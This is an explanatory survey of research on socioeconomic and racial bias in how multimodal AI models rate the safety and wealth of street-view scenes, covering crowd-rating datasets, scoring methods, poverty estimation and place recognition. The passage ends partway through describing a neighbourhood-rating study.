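# Socioeconomic Bias in How Multimodal AI Models Judge Street Scenes

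## What a street-scene judgement is and when it counts as biased

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text. Given a photograph of a street, it can judge the street as safe or unsafe, pleasant or grim, wealthy or run-down. Researchers now gather these judgements in bulk from street-view images, which mapping services such as Google Street View and Mapillary take from public roads. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, scored 654,115 such images from Manchester and Huddersfield to steer pedestrians towards streets that look safer. A judgement is socioeconomically biased when the model marks a place down for looking poor by more than the street's visible condition or the measured risk there justifies.

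An imaginary photograph shows a street of small terraced houses. The cars are old, the window frames are cheap plastic and the corner shop has a hand-painted sign. The pavement is swept, and there is no graffiti, litter or broken glass. A user gives a model the photograph and asks for a sentiment label, a safety score from 1 to 10 and a guess at local income. The model returns "negative", 4 and "below average".

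The income guess is probably right. The other two answers carry valence, meaning they place the street somewhere between bad and good. A sentiment label gives valence as a category, such as negative, neutral or positive. The 4 is a score for perceived safety, which is how safe a place looks to an observer and may have little to do with the crime police record there. Researchers use "disorder" to mean visible signs of neglect or rule-breaking, such as litter, graffiti or broken windows. A class cue is anything in an image from which a viewer could guess income or social class. The "negative" label and the 4 are suspicious because this street has plenty of class cues but no disorder.

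### Two kinds of model

Some models only compare pictures with phrases. The best-known family is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), whose members are encoders, which convert a picture or a phrase into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Embeddings of pictures and phrases share the same numerical space. To classify a photograph, the user writes the candidate labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the original CLIP paper, describes how the system then computes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each label's embedding (1 if the two lists point the same way, lower as they diverge), scales the results by a "temperature", and converts them with a softmax function into probabilities that add up to 100%.

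The last step can make a small difference in similarity look like a confident judgement. Suppose the terraced street has a similarity of 0.24 with "a run-down street" and 0.22 with "a pleasant street". At a temperature of 0.01, that difference of 0.02 becomes roughly 88% for "run-down" and 12% for "pleasant". The model also can't return "neither" unless the user includes it as an option.

Other models answer questions in ordinary words. *From Street View Imagery to Street Quality Indicators* (Perez and Fusco, 2026) describes their usual design, in which a visual encoder, typically one based on CLIP, feeds a large language model. Because the language model brings general knowledge of the world, its answers can go beyond what is visible. If a parked car hides half the pavement, the model can still estimate the pavement's width from the visible part and the size of the car. This kind of inference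 is useful for measuring pavements, but nothing in the design limits it to them, and the model could also infer from old cars a danger that the photograph doesn't show.

CLIP cannot write descriptions, so a user who wants to know why it scored a street low has only numbers to go on. Parkinson and colleagues tested whether using readable text instead reduces accuracy. They had captioning models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Florence-2, describe each image, then predicted perceived risk from the captions alone. These predictions were about as accurate as those from CLIP embeddings, but the two test sets held only 49 and 99 images.

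### Recognising poverty and penalising it

An estimate that an area is poor doesn't rate the area as good or bad. In *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence*, Howell, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to list visible features in 19,480 street-view images of the Phoenix area, such as housing type, façade condition and vegetation, and then to estimate the share of households in poverty. The estimates accounted for 60% of the variation in official poverty rates between neighbourhoods. A city could use such figures to decide where to plant trees. The income guess of "below average" for the terraced street is the same kind of estimate.

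Lowering a street's score for litter or smashed windows differs from lowering it for class cues. Residents complain about litter too, and a street-cleaning crew can remove it. Since poorer areas often get less maintenance, a model that deducts points for litter will deduct more in poorer areas, even if class cues have no influence on it.

A model can also react negatively to poverty itself, giving a worse output when only the class cues have changed. *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025) presents a taxonomy of such prejudices in human speech, including overestimating the correlation between poverty and crime and associating poverty with bad hygiene. A street-scene model would show the equivalent if it rated the swept terrace unsafe because the houses are cheap. One way to tell the reactions apart is to check what raises the score. The model was responding to disorder if sweeping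 an untidy street raises it, and to class if newer cars do.

Some features are hard to classify. Peeling paint is a sign of both neglect and an owner with little money, so anyone who audits a model has to decide which to count it as and state that choice.

### The raw gap and the adjusted gap

The simplest evidence of bias is the raw gap, which is the difference in average valence or score between poorer and richer areas. The adjusted gap is the part that remains after the researcher accounts for visible conditions, measured risk or both, usually by regression or by matching similar streets.

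The raw gap in scores between richer and poorer areas cannot show whether a model is biased. In an invented example, 10% of streets in a richer area and 60% in a poorer one have litter, and two models score all of these streets for safety from 1 to 10.

| | Richer area | Poorer area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, tidy streets | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Model A, littered streets | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Model A, all streets | 6.7 | 5.2 | 1.5 (raw) |
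| Model B, tidy streets | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B, littered streets | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B, all streets | 6.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 (raw) |

Model A produces a raw gap of 1.5 points, but it gives the tidy terrace in the poorer area the same score as a tidy street in the richer one, so its adjusted gap is zero. Model B takes a further half point off every street in the poorer area, tidy or not, so its adjusted gap is half a point. Even this gap may not be bias, because the deduction might reflect an unmeasured difference between the areas, such as street lighting.

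Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The reverse mistake, controlling for a variable through which the discrimination operates, is easier to miss. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with redlining, the historical American practice of denying mortgages to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because lenders discriminated by neighbourhood. Adjusting street-scene judgements for building materials, the age of the cars and the style of the shop signs would likewise remove a penalty on poverty from the statistics, because the penalty operates through those cues.

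The effect can be large in real data. In 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police, Jung and colleagues found substantially larger racial disparities in weapon searches when they adjusted only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon than when they adjusted for everything on record. The adjustment should therefore include only factors that could justify a lower score. For an upkeep score, litter is such a factor, but the price of the cars is not.

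### Four standards a score can meet or miss

What justifies a score depends on what it ought to match, and researchers have used at least four different yardsticks.

The most common standard is average human opinion. Many safety models learn from Place Pulse 2.0, a collection of crowd comparisons of street-view images from 56 cities, and are considered accurate when they reproduce the crowd's preferences. But Parkinson and colleagues, who collected 3,669 local ratings of 494 images, calculated that disagreement between raters would limit even an ideal model to a correlation of 0.737. Their own system reached 0.262. The average also depends on who the raters are. Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, surveyed 1,000 people in five countries and found that in the United States, the lowest income bracket gave significantly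 different safety ratings from the middle and upper brackets. A crowd can also be prejudiced against poor streets, and a model that matches it perfectly will copy that prejudice.

Residents' opinions are an alternative, since residents know things that a photograph leaves out. Residents do not always favour their own city. In the survey by Quintana and colleagues, participants from Santiago rated their own city lower than the other cities on every positive quality, while those from the San Francisco area mostly rated theirs higher. Researchers sometimes use a persona prompt as a cheaper substitute for surveying residents, instructing the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a low-income resident. The model's answers still need checking against those of actual residents. Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware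 and Negotiated*, argues that affected communities should have a say in the categories and scoring rules before anyone uses a model's output to justify a decision about their streets.

A stricter test judges the score only against visible conditions, such as litter or broken windows. Two people checking the same photograph usually agree on these, and models tend to do better on them too. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compared seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with local annotators on 100 Montreal scenes, half of them synthetic. Most of the models agreed with people more closely on visible properties than on subjective impressions. The "negative" score for the terraced street fails this test, but the test cannot show whether a spotless street is dangerous at night.

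For that, researchers use measured outcomes, above all recorded crime. This measure is also flawed, though it looks like the most objective of the four. Police records depend on where people report offences and where officers patrol. Parkinson and colleagues note that these records under-represent the offences most relevant to violence against women. Mushkani points to predictive policing, where a model trained on police-recorded crime can send officers back to places they already patrol, and the new records then appear to confirm the prediction. Homicide figures are less affected by patrol patterns, because police learn of nearly every killing wherever they patrol, and some researchers use them as a cross-check.

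A safety score for Stockholm shows that two of these standards can give opposite results. In *Crime and Visually Perceived Safety of the Built Environment*, Abraham, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked city residents which of two street views felt safer. They trained a specialised image-scoring network, not a multimodal model, on the answers and applied it across the municipality. The network gave clusters of low scores to northern districts such as Husby and Akalla, where many residents have low incomes. Police records for the disadvantaged north show clusters of significantly low street theft and vandalism. Large parts of the city centre had high scores and high crime.

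The low score for the north is a fair report of how such places look to Stockholm's residents. It is unfair to the north, and too favourable to the centre, if the standard is recorded theft and vandalism. It might also be unfair by the standard of Husby's own residents, whose opinions may differ from those of Stockholm's residents at large. Abraham and colleagues also found that average income still predicted the safety score after they controlled for crime, parks, restaurants and several other factors. This is an adjusted gap with respect to crime, but it could still reflect visible conditions, because they did not control for litter or the state of the façades. The crime figures may also be too low in places where people distrust the police and report less.

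### Why income and race overlap

In a segregated city, a penalty on poor-looking streets is usually a penalty on race as well as income. *Separate and Unequal* (2021), which used American survey data from 2014–18, found that a Black household needed more than $65,000 a year to live in a median-income neighbourhood, while white households with $21,000 lived in such neighbourhoods. Stanford News (2015) reported an earlier study by the Stanford researcher Sean Reardon, who said that Black families live in poorer neighbourhoods than white families with the same income.

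Suppose a model takes one point off every street in a neighbourhood below the median. When a white household and a Black household each earn $40,000, the white household typically lives in a neighbourhood above the median and the Black household in one below it. In that case, only the Black household's street loses a point, despite their equal incomes.

This can happen even when no people are visible. *CityLens* (2025), a benchmark for estimating socioeconomic conditions from images, notes that street-view platforms blur faces and number plates. In *Digital divides in scene recognition*, Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024) used only photographs of homes with no people in them, and CLIP still associated the poorer homes more strongly with negative words. In the Phoenix study, Howell and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make no inferences about individuals, but its poverty estimates still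 put formerly redlined neighbourhoods 0.58 standard deviations above the others, close to the 0.64 in official statistics. The effects of redlining, a racial policy from the 1930s, are still visible in the buildings and trees. GPT-4o was only estimating poverty, but a model that judged those features negatively would rate the same neighbourhoods lower.

American law calls this kind of harm disparate impact. Under this doctrine, which Jung and colleagues trace to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a practice can be discriminatory if it has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect. The doctrine covers only certain fields, including housing and employment, so whether it applies to a street score depends on how the score is used.

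The overlap also makes it hard to tell which reaction an auditor has found. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) asked seven language models to rate the safety of walking at night in neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, using text prompts that named the neighbourhood but included no photograph. In Chicago, the share of Black residents and the rate of violent crime are so closely correlated (0.75) that the data can't show which of them lowered the ratings. In Los Angeles, the effects could be separated. After adjustment for crime and income, all seven models gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with a larger share of Hispanic residents. With crime and income held equal, GPT-4o-mini rated a neighbourhood that is 78% Hispanic 1.14 points out of 10 lower than one that is 11% Hispanic. An auditor who had recorded income but not ethnicity could have attributed part of that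 difference to poverty.

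## The human ratings behind the models

Language models rated Hispanic neighbourhoods of Los Angeles as less safe than others with the same levels of crime and income. Sociologists had found a similar pattern in people decades earlier, with residents of American cities perceiving more disorder and crime in minority neighbourhoods, and often in poor ones, than street observations or police records can explain. Researchers have since collected more than a million snap judgements of street photographs and trained models to reproduce them.

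### Perceived and observed disorder

In *Seeing Disorder* (2004), Sampson and Raudenbush tested whether people's sense of disorder follows from what is on the street. They studied about 500 census block groups in Chicago, each with roughly 1,300 people. Their later summary, *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder* (2005), describes how they measured disorder in two ways in 1995. Interviewers asked 3,585 randomly chosen adults whether litter, graffiti, vacant housing, public drinking, fighting and drug-dealing were a big problem locally, somewhat of a problem or not a problem. Trained observers drove slowly down every street, filming both sides and logging what they saw.

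Observed disorder accounted for 73% of the variation between neighbourhoods in how much disorder residents perceived. The sociologists then added each neighbourhood's poverty rate and its shares of Black and Latino residents to the regression. All three predicted more perceived disorder at the same level of observed disorder. Much of what had looked like a reaction to litter and graffiti was a reaction to who lived there, since the coefficient for physical disorder disappeared once these variables were added. The coefficient for social disorder, such as public drinking, fell by half.

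As the Black share of a neighbourhood rose, residents of every group perceived more disorder. This included Black residents, although they reported less disorder than their white neighbours in the same block group. The respondents' own socioeconomic status made no difference. Hostility between groups doesn't explain these results well, and Sampson and Raudenbush attribute the pattern to a stereotype that people absorb whether or not they are prejudiced.

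Residents might know things that a camera car misses, especially one that films only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. To test this, the sociologists used a 2002 survey of 725 community leaders, such as business owners, clergy and police, who had responsibilities in these neighbourhoods but lived elsewhere. Leaders still perceived more disorder where a larger share of residents were Black, even when observed disorder and the residents' own perceptions were equal. That answers much of the objection for race, but the test didn't examine poverty.

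Perceptions of crime follow a similar pattern. Quillian and Pager (2001), in *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime*, matched surveys from three cities with census data and police statistics. Because police statistics miss unreported crimes, Quillian and Pager also estimated crime in Chicago and Seattle from respondents' accounts of having been victims. The table shows how many standard deviations perceived crime changes when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

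| City and survey year | Residents analysed | Share of young Black men | Police-recorded crime | Share of poor residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1978 | 2,796 | 0.23 | 0.09 | No significant effect |
| Seattle, 1990 | 4,494 | 0.057 | 0.076 | More perceived crime |
| Baltimore, 1994 | 609 | More perceived crime (share of all Black residents) | No significant effect | More perceived crime, but not significant after adjustment for upkeep |

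In Chicago, the share of young Black men mattered about two and a half times as much as the recorded crime rate. Adjusting for noisy neighbours and insults in the street reduced the coefficient for the share of young Black men by about 15%, and adding trained raters' counts of litter and broken windows barely changed it. Quillian and Pager acknowledge that some unmeasured feature of the neighbourhoods could still explain part of the effect.

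Their evidence on poverty is weaker. In Seattle, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of poor residents raised the odds of a less favourable answer about safety by roughly a quarter. In Baltimore, poverty was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included the condition of the buildings. That would be expected if people were reacting to neglect, but a sample of 30 neighbourhoods could easily miss a real effect. Together with the Chicago disorder study, these results are stronger evidence of a penalty on minority neighbourhoods than of a separate penalty on poor ones.

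The effect sizes also do not carry over to photographs. Quillian and Pager expected race to matter so much because residents can see their neighbours' race, while poverty is harder to judge by eye. Street-view images, by contrast, show a lot of housing and few people, whose faces are blurred.

### How Place Pulse collected its ratings

The best-known ratings of street photographs come from Place Pulse, a project of the MIT Media Lab. *The Collaborative Image of The City* (Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo, 2013) reported on the first version, which covered New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg. In New York, perceived safety and perceived class correlated with the number of homicides in a zip code, even after the analysis controlled for income, population, area and age. The ratings therefore contained some information about real danger, though such ratings can still exaggerate the danger of poor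 streets.

Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning the City*, describe the much larger Place Pulse 2.0, which worked as follows.

1. The team laid a uniform grid of points over 56 cities in 28 countries and downloaded 110,988 Google Street View images, which Google had taken between 2007 and 2012.
2. A visitor to the website picked one of six questions: which place looks safer, livelier, more boring, wealthier, more depressing or more beautiful.
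3. The site showed two randomly chosen images side by side, and the visitor clicked on one of them or marked them as equal.
4. Between May 2013 and February 2016, 81,630 visitors made 1,169,078 comparisons, of which 370,134 answered "Which place looks safer?"

The safety question didn't say safe from what. One visitor may have thought of muggers and another of traffic.

The visitors were not a representative sample of any population. Some came through media coverage and others through Facebook advertisements aimed at English speakers interested in online games, architecture, cities, sociology or urban planning. About 31.4% were from the United States and 22.4% from India. Thirty visitors made more than 1,000 comparisons each. The images were also unevenly distributed, with 65% from Europe and North America and under 5% from Africa.

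Dubey and colleagues collected no demographic information. They relied on the first Place Pulse study, which had found that age, gender and location didn't drive preferences, and they took this to show "no significant cultural bias". That earlier check didn't cover income, and without income data nobody can use their dataset to test whether richer visitors rated poorer streets lower.

### From clicks to a score

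A click shows only that a rater chose one image over another, but most models need a score for each image. These scores usually come from TrueSkill, a Microsoft system for ranking the players of a game, which treats each image as a player and each click as a match. Muller, Nathvani and colleagues (2022), in *City-Wide Perceptions of Neighbourhood Quality using Street View Images*, explain that every image starts with a score of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3, or about 8.3. The score rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is surprising or the score is still uncertain.

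Suppose visitors compare three imaginary photographs for safety: a leafy avenue of large houses, the swept terrace described earlier and a littered lane. With TrueSkill's standard settings and no ties, the scores change as follows.

| | Leafy avenue | Swept terrace | Littered lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Avenue beats terrace | 29.2 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Terrace beats lane | 29.2 | 25.0 | 19.3 |
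| Avenue beats lane | 30.7 | 25.0 | 17.9 |

The last result moves the scores by only about 1.5 points, because the avenue was already the favourite. Researchers often rescale the final scores to run from 0 to 10, which here gives the avenue 10, the terrace 5.6 and the lane 0.

The terrace would have scored 29.2 without its loss to the avenue, and the data don't record why the visitor chose the avenue. The visitor may have liked the trees, or may have assumed that people in large houses don't commit robbery. If so, a class cue lowered the terrace's safety score, and a model trained on that score will be trained to match it.

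Real scores are also noisy. Dubey and colleagues note that TrueSkill needs 24 to 36 comparisons per image for a stable ranking, but Place Pulse 2.0 collected an average of only 3.35 per image for each question. Safety had the most, with about 7.7. Muller and colleagues calculated scores with an average uncertainty of 3.4 points for safety and 5.7 for wealth, so a difference of a few points between two streets may mean nothing.

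To get round the shortage, Dubey's team trained a neural network directly on the pairs. The network gives each image a score, and part of its training penalty is max(0, loser's score − winner's score)². This term is zero if the image the visitor chose scores higher. If the network gives the terrace 4 and the winning avenue 3, the term is 1, and training lowers the terrace's score and raises the avenue's. The best version predicted 73.5% of safety choices in pairs held back from training, where guessing would get 50%.

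The team then had the network judge 30 random pairings per image and used TrueSkill to turn the results into scores. Safety and wealth scores shared 65% of their variation, and safety and beauty scores shared 83%. These figures describe the network's output, not the visitors' answers. They also don't establish prejudice, since wealthy streets may be better kept. But they do mean that a model trained on this crowd's judgments of "safe" also learns a good deal about "wealthy".

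### How the rater changes the rating

The survey by Quintana and colleagues recorded information about its participants that Place Pulse had left out. The participants, 200 from each of the five countries, compared 400 images and gave their gender, age, education, income, race or ethnicity, and personality traits. Within countries, groups differed more often on safety than on any other question. Americans in the lowest income bracket rated safety differently from everyone else, and Americans with bachelor's degrees differed from those with postgraduate degrees. Men and women also differed on safety across all five countries combined. Ratings differed by personality about as often as by demographics.

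However, no demographic group in Santiago or Singapore differed significantly from another on any question. The American income result may be based on as few as 20 images, each with at least four comparisons per group, and testing so many traits, countries and questions will produce some differences by chance. The study is good evidence that a single average hides disagreement, but weak evidence of how poorer and richer raters differ.

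Quintana and colleagues also ran a model trained on Place Pulse 2.0 on their images. Its median scores were higher than their participants' on every positive quality, by 15% for safety, 24% for wealth, 38% for beauty and 71% for liveliness. The errors varied by city, which matters because raising every street's score equally wouldn't penalise poor streets. The model scored Abuja as 31% more depressing than the participants did, and San Francisco as 37% less depressing. Place Pulse 2.0 contains no Nigerian city, so unfamiliar architecture could explain the Abuja result as well as poverty could. *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) also notes that models trained on Place Pulse predict perceptions poorly in developing regions.

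Familiarity with a place also matters. In *Assessing differences in safety perceptions using GeoAI and survey across neighbourhoods*, Kang, Abraham and colleagues (2023) compared how safe Stockholm's streets look to people from across the city with how safe the residents of each area feel. They measured the first with a network's image score, like the one Abraham and colleagues used, based on 23,710 comparisons of 4,953 street views. For the second, they used the city's 2020 safety survey, which asked 20,781 residents about feeling safe in their neighbourhood, going out alone late at night and worrying about crime. Across 419 small areas, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.286.

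Income accounts for some of the mismatch. As in Abraham and colleagues' study, richer areas had higher image scores even after adjustment for other factors, but their residents did not feel significantly safer. The richer the area, the safer it looked in the photographs relative to how safe its residents felt. Commercial districts also looked safer in the images than they felt to their residents.

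Kang and colleagues didn't measure upkeep either, so better upkeep could again explain the income result just as well as a class penalty could. Some of the survey questions were also about nights and worry, which a daytime photograph can't show. And residents' feelings are not always more favorable to disadvantaged areas than the image scores are. People felt less safe where more of the population was foreign-born, while the image scores had no significant link with that share once the analysis allowed for similarities between adjacent areas.

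Using local raters made the model better at predicting local impressions. On the sampled Stockholm images, the network trained on Stockholm residents' ratings had a mean squared error of 0.82, against 1.86 for a model trained on Place Pulse. The scores didn't differ significantly by gender or between Stockholm raters under and over 50. The team didn't compare raters by income.

### Learning from ratings and learning from the web

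The networks built by Dubey's team and the model that Quintana's team tested learned directly from the crowd's verdicts. In *A natural language processing-based approach* (2023), a captioning model first described each Place Pulse image in words, and the researchers then trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the crowd's scores from those descriptions instead of from pixels. The target was still the crowd's opinion. The ratings remain easy to reuse because Salesses and Hidalgo released them to the public in *Place Pulse* (2020). *Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze* (2026) still presents the project as a milestone of the field.

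How these models turn ratings into scores is well documented, but the claim that the ratings penalise poverty is an inference. The Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore studies asked residents about their own neighbourhoods, whereas Place Pulse asked strangers about photographs and recorded neither their reasons nor the condition of the street. Quillian and Pager expected stereotypes to have more influence on people who know an area less well. If so, stereotypes would influence Place Pulse raters more than residents, but the three surveys covered only residents and couldn't test this.

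General models such as CLIP and GPT-4o can judge a street without training on street ratings. They learn largely from text and captioned images from the web, where estate agents, journalists, travellers and residents describe neighbourhoods. If these writers use harsher words for poor streets than for equally tidy rich ones, a model that learns which words accompany which pictures will learn the difference. Researchers already use general models in place of crowdsourced human raters. *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models* uses automatic rankings to give a set of reference images safety scores, then scores a whole city from that set.

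For general models, researchers can only infer how human prejudice might reach the street scores. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often its web pages pair cheap housing with words for danger, or check whether it includes the public Place Pulse files. Later training on human feedback could strengthen or weaken whatever associations the model learned. Greene and colleagues found that CLIP associates poorer homes with negative words, but their finding doesn't show which texts or images the association came from.

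## How a model can tell that an area is poor

A model can infer that a street is poor from class cues in the photograph, such as cheap window frames and old cars. It can also recognise the place and draw on what people have written about it. With the swept terrace, a model could infer a low income from the houses, or it could read the neighbourhood's name on the shop sign and reproduce the neighbourhood's reputation.

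### Reading poverty from the picture

The Phoenix study by Howell and colleagues used visible cues in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o filled in a form about a street-view image. It chose a housing type from a fixed list, noted problems with the façade and ticked any of 14 signs of deprivation, including debris, potholes, cracked pavements, window bars and very old vehicles. For the terrace, the form might list only a townhouse and a very old vehicle. In the second stage, GPT-4o received the completed form in a new prompt and estimated the share of households in poverty. It first picked one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and then a figure within it.

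The team ran this procedure five times per image and averaged the answers, first for each image and then for each of 1,145 census block groups. The averages accounted for 60% of the variation in official poverty rates, compared with 29% for a conventional program that labels each pixel as something such as tree, road or building. Census data on ethnicity, education and other population characteristics accounted for 56%. Adding GPT-4o's estimates to that data raised the figure to 69%, so the photographs contained information about poverty that the population data didn't.

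GPT-4o was much better at ranking areas by poverty than at estimating their poverty rates. In the redlined block groups, the official poverty rate averaged 62%, while GPT-4o's estimate averaged 20%. In the affluent areas used for comparison, the figures were 13% and 4%. Both estimates were about a third of the official rate, so the redlined areas still ranked as poorer.

The size of the gap between areas is less certain. When Howell and colleagues analysed all their measures together, GPT-4o's estimates and the census data showed closely similar effects of redlining. But in a separate comparison with the affluent areas, which accounted for similarities between adjacent block groups, redlined areas were 0.68 standard deviations poorer by GPT-4o's estimates and 0.35 by the census. The sample contained only 27 redlined block groups.

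The study doesn't show how far GPT-4o relied on signs of class rather than disorder, because the form lists debris alongside old cars, and window bars could indicate poverty or fear of burglary. The researchers also wrote the list, so the results don't show which features GPT-4o would use if a user simply asked how poor a street looked.

### Where visual estimates succeed and fail

Results from other cities are weaker. *CityLens* tested 17 models on 11 indicators in 17 cities. The researchers collected figures on median income and poverty but left them out of the final tests, so the closest substitutes are economic output (GDP), house prices and the share of residents with a degree.

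In the most successful of the three methods, the models only described what was visible. Each model scored ten street-view images per area for 13 features, such as greenery, façades and vehicles, and a regression predicted the indicator from those scores. The table gives R², the share of variation in the indicator that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than predicting the average for every area, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

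| Indicator | Weakest of 17 models | Strongest of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.19 (Phi-4-multimodal) | 0.52 (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) |
| Share of residents with a degree | 0.00 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 0.31 (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) |
| House prices | 0.04 (Gemma 3 4B) | 0.24 (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| Violent crime | 0.01 (Nova Lite) | 0.11 (Llama 4 Maverick) |

The best results are for GDP, but GDP is a poor substitute for income. It measures what an area produces, so an office district can have a high GDP even if the people living nearby are poor. The GDP test also pooled areas from 13 cities around the world, so a model could do fairly well by telling Nairobi from Tokyo without detecting any differences within either city.

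The comparison between degrees and violent crime is more useful here because both tests used American census tracts. Visible features predicted education, which is closely tied to class, much better than they predicted violence. A model rating a street's safety from a photograph may therefore have better evidence of who lives there than of how dangerous the street is. However, *CityLens* counted crimes per tract without dividing by population, which may have made crime harder to predict.

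*OpenCity3D* (Bieri, Zamboni et al., 2025) found a similar but less consistent pattern in aerial views. The study used SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, to score how closely buildings in seven US cities matched "expensive property" rather than "cheap property". The scores' correlation with sale prices ranged from 0.28 in Boston to 0.67 in San Francisco. A "dangerous neighborhood" score correlated only weakly (0.30) with armed crime in Buenos Aires, and wrongly marked the port and a park as dangerous. GPT-4o's scores correlated better with crime there (0.54), but their correlation with house prices in Los Angeles was only 0.19.

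Accuracy also varied greatly by city in *CityLens*. With features extracted by Gemma 3 12B, R² for GDP was above 0.43 in Shanghai, San Francisco and São Paulo, but around zero or negative in Mumbai and Moscow. It averaged 0.40 for cities in the Global North and 0.17 for those in the Global South. The researchers suggest that accuracy is lower where rich and poor people live closer together, because a street's appearance is then a weaker guide to its wealth, and where street-view coverage is worse. A method that works in San Francisco could therefore mistake ordinary housing in Mumbai for a sign of poverty.

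Asking the models for a figure directly usually gave worse results. Many answers clustered around the city's average, so the models missed the differences between neighbourhoods. In a test of Llama 4 Maverick on house prices, accuracy rose as the number of street-view images increased from 1 to 20.

Training can considerably improve a model's estimates. In *CityRiSE*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,109 examples. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training made the answers with the highest rewards more likely. The model earned rewards for estimates close to the true value and for mentioning visible features such as buildings, vehicles and greenery.

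| Indicator (R²) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a degree, cities used in training | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| Share with a degree, new cities | −0.92 | 0.29 |
| GDP, new cities | −0.14 | 0.39 |
| House prices, an indicator not used in training | −0.03 | 0.22 |

The trained model depended on the street-view photographs. When Liu and colleagues removed them and left only the satellite image, R² for house prices fell from 0.22 to −0.28.

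The researchers also trained the model to work out where a photograph was taken. It earned an extra reward for mentioning the location, because a model that has identified a city can use what it has learned about typical wealth there. Another training task was to name the city in a photograph. In an example from the paper, the trained model took the motorcycles, roads and architecture as signs of East Africa before estimating the area's status. It is unclear how much the location reward helped, because the experiments removed it only together with the rewards for visible features.

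### Recognising the place

Models are good at naming the city in an ordinary street photograph. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two smaller models on 1,200 Google Street View images from 111 cities, after removing any location data from the files. On 60 large cities, GPT-4o named the right city 67% of the time and Gemini 62%. University students who tried 100 of the images without a search engine were right 1.7% of the time, compared with about 64% for the two leading models.

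Memorised photographs don't seem to explain the result. In three American cities, accuracy was 84.6% on images from 2019 and 82.5% on images from 2024, which were newer than the models. GPT-4o also placed all the researchers' own unpublished photographs of Bangkok and Chicago correctly.

The models favoured famous places. Average accuracy across the four models was 52% for cities with more than 10 million people and 39% for smaller ones. It was 49% for cities with many millionaires, which the researchers classed as developed, and 42% for the rest, so size mattered more than wealth. When a model recognised the country but not the city, it often answered with the country's best-known city. Lagos made up 10% of the Nigerian images but 44% of GPT-4o's answers to them, and it never answered Nnewi or Uyo.

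Visible wealth also influenced these guesses. GPT-4o mistook modern street scenes in Cape Town for San Diego and Nice, and Llama 3.2 placed a clean, orderly street in Brasília in Sydney. Huang and colleagues give these as examples and didn't measure how common such mistakes are. Still, the examples suggest that class cues and place recognition can reinforce each other, since a street that looks poor may lead a model to guess the wrong city, and that city's reputation may then affect its judgment.

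A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it recognised the place. Gemini correctly identified a street in Kano, Nigeria, after writing that it could see no number plates or signs clear enough to confirm the location.

However, a model that knows only that a photograph shows Chicago has no reason to rate the city's poorer districts below its richer ones. In the 60-city test, the four models named the exact street in only 1.4% of cases, and Huang and colleagues didn't ask for the neighbourhood. A later benchmark, *Where on Earth?* (2025), combined country questions with street-level searches and let models use the web. The best of its 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 56%, but that figure doesn't measure neighbourhood recognition either.

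Often the model doesn't need to recognise the place, because the user supplies the location. When *CityLens* asked models for figures directly, its prompts named the city, so even in the tests with images, the models could use what they had learned about it. *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (2026) compared the image prompts from *CityLens* with prompts that gave the location and the scores of the five nearest areas. For every model and task, the prompts with neighbouring scores produced similar or smaller errors. A good estimate therefore doesn't prove that a model has read poverty from a photograph. The result also doesn't prove that the models ignored the pictures, because real scores from neighbouring areas are strong evidence in themselves.

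In *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026), a more recent model, GPT-5.4, estimated household incomes without photographs, using text about local amenities and people's movements. It correctly located the broad rich and poor areas of three cities but gave neighbouring areas overly similar estimates. Amenities are also clues to income, so the test did not measure only what the model had learned about each place.

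### What a neighbourhood's name does to a safety rating

Nguyen and Lin isolated the effect of reputation by leaving out images altogether. They had their seven language models rate 77 neighbourhoods in Chicago and 109 in Los Angeles from 1 to 10 for safety at night, and identified each neighbourhood in three ways:

- by its coordinates
- by its name
- by both

Nguyen and Lin recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the ten ratings and calculated the weighted average rating, which picks up smaller differences than the single most likely answer. They then compared the ratings with violent crime records and census data.

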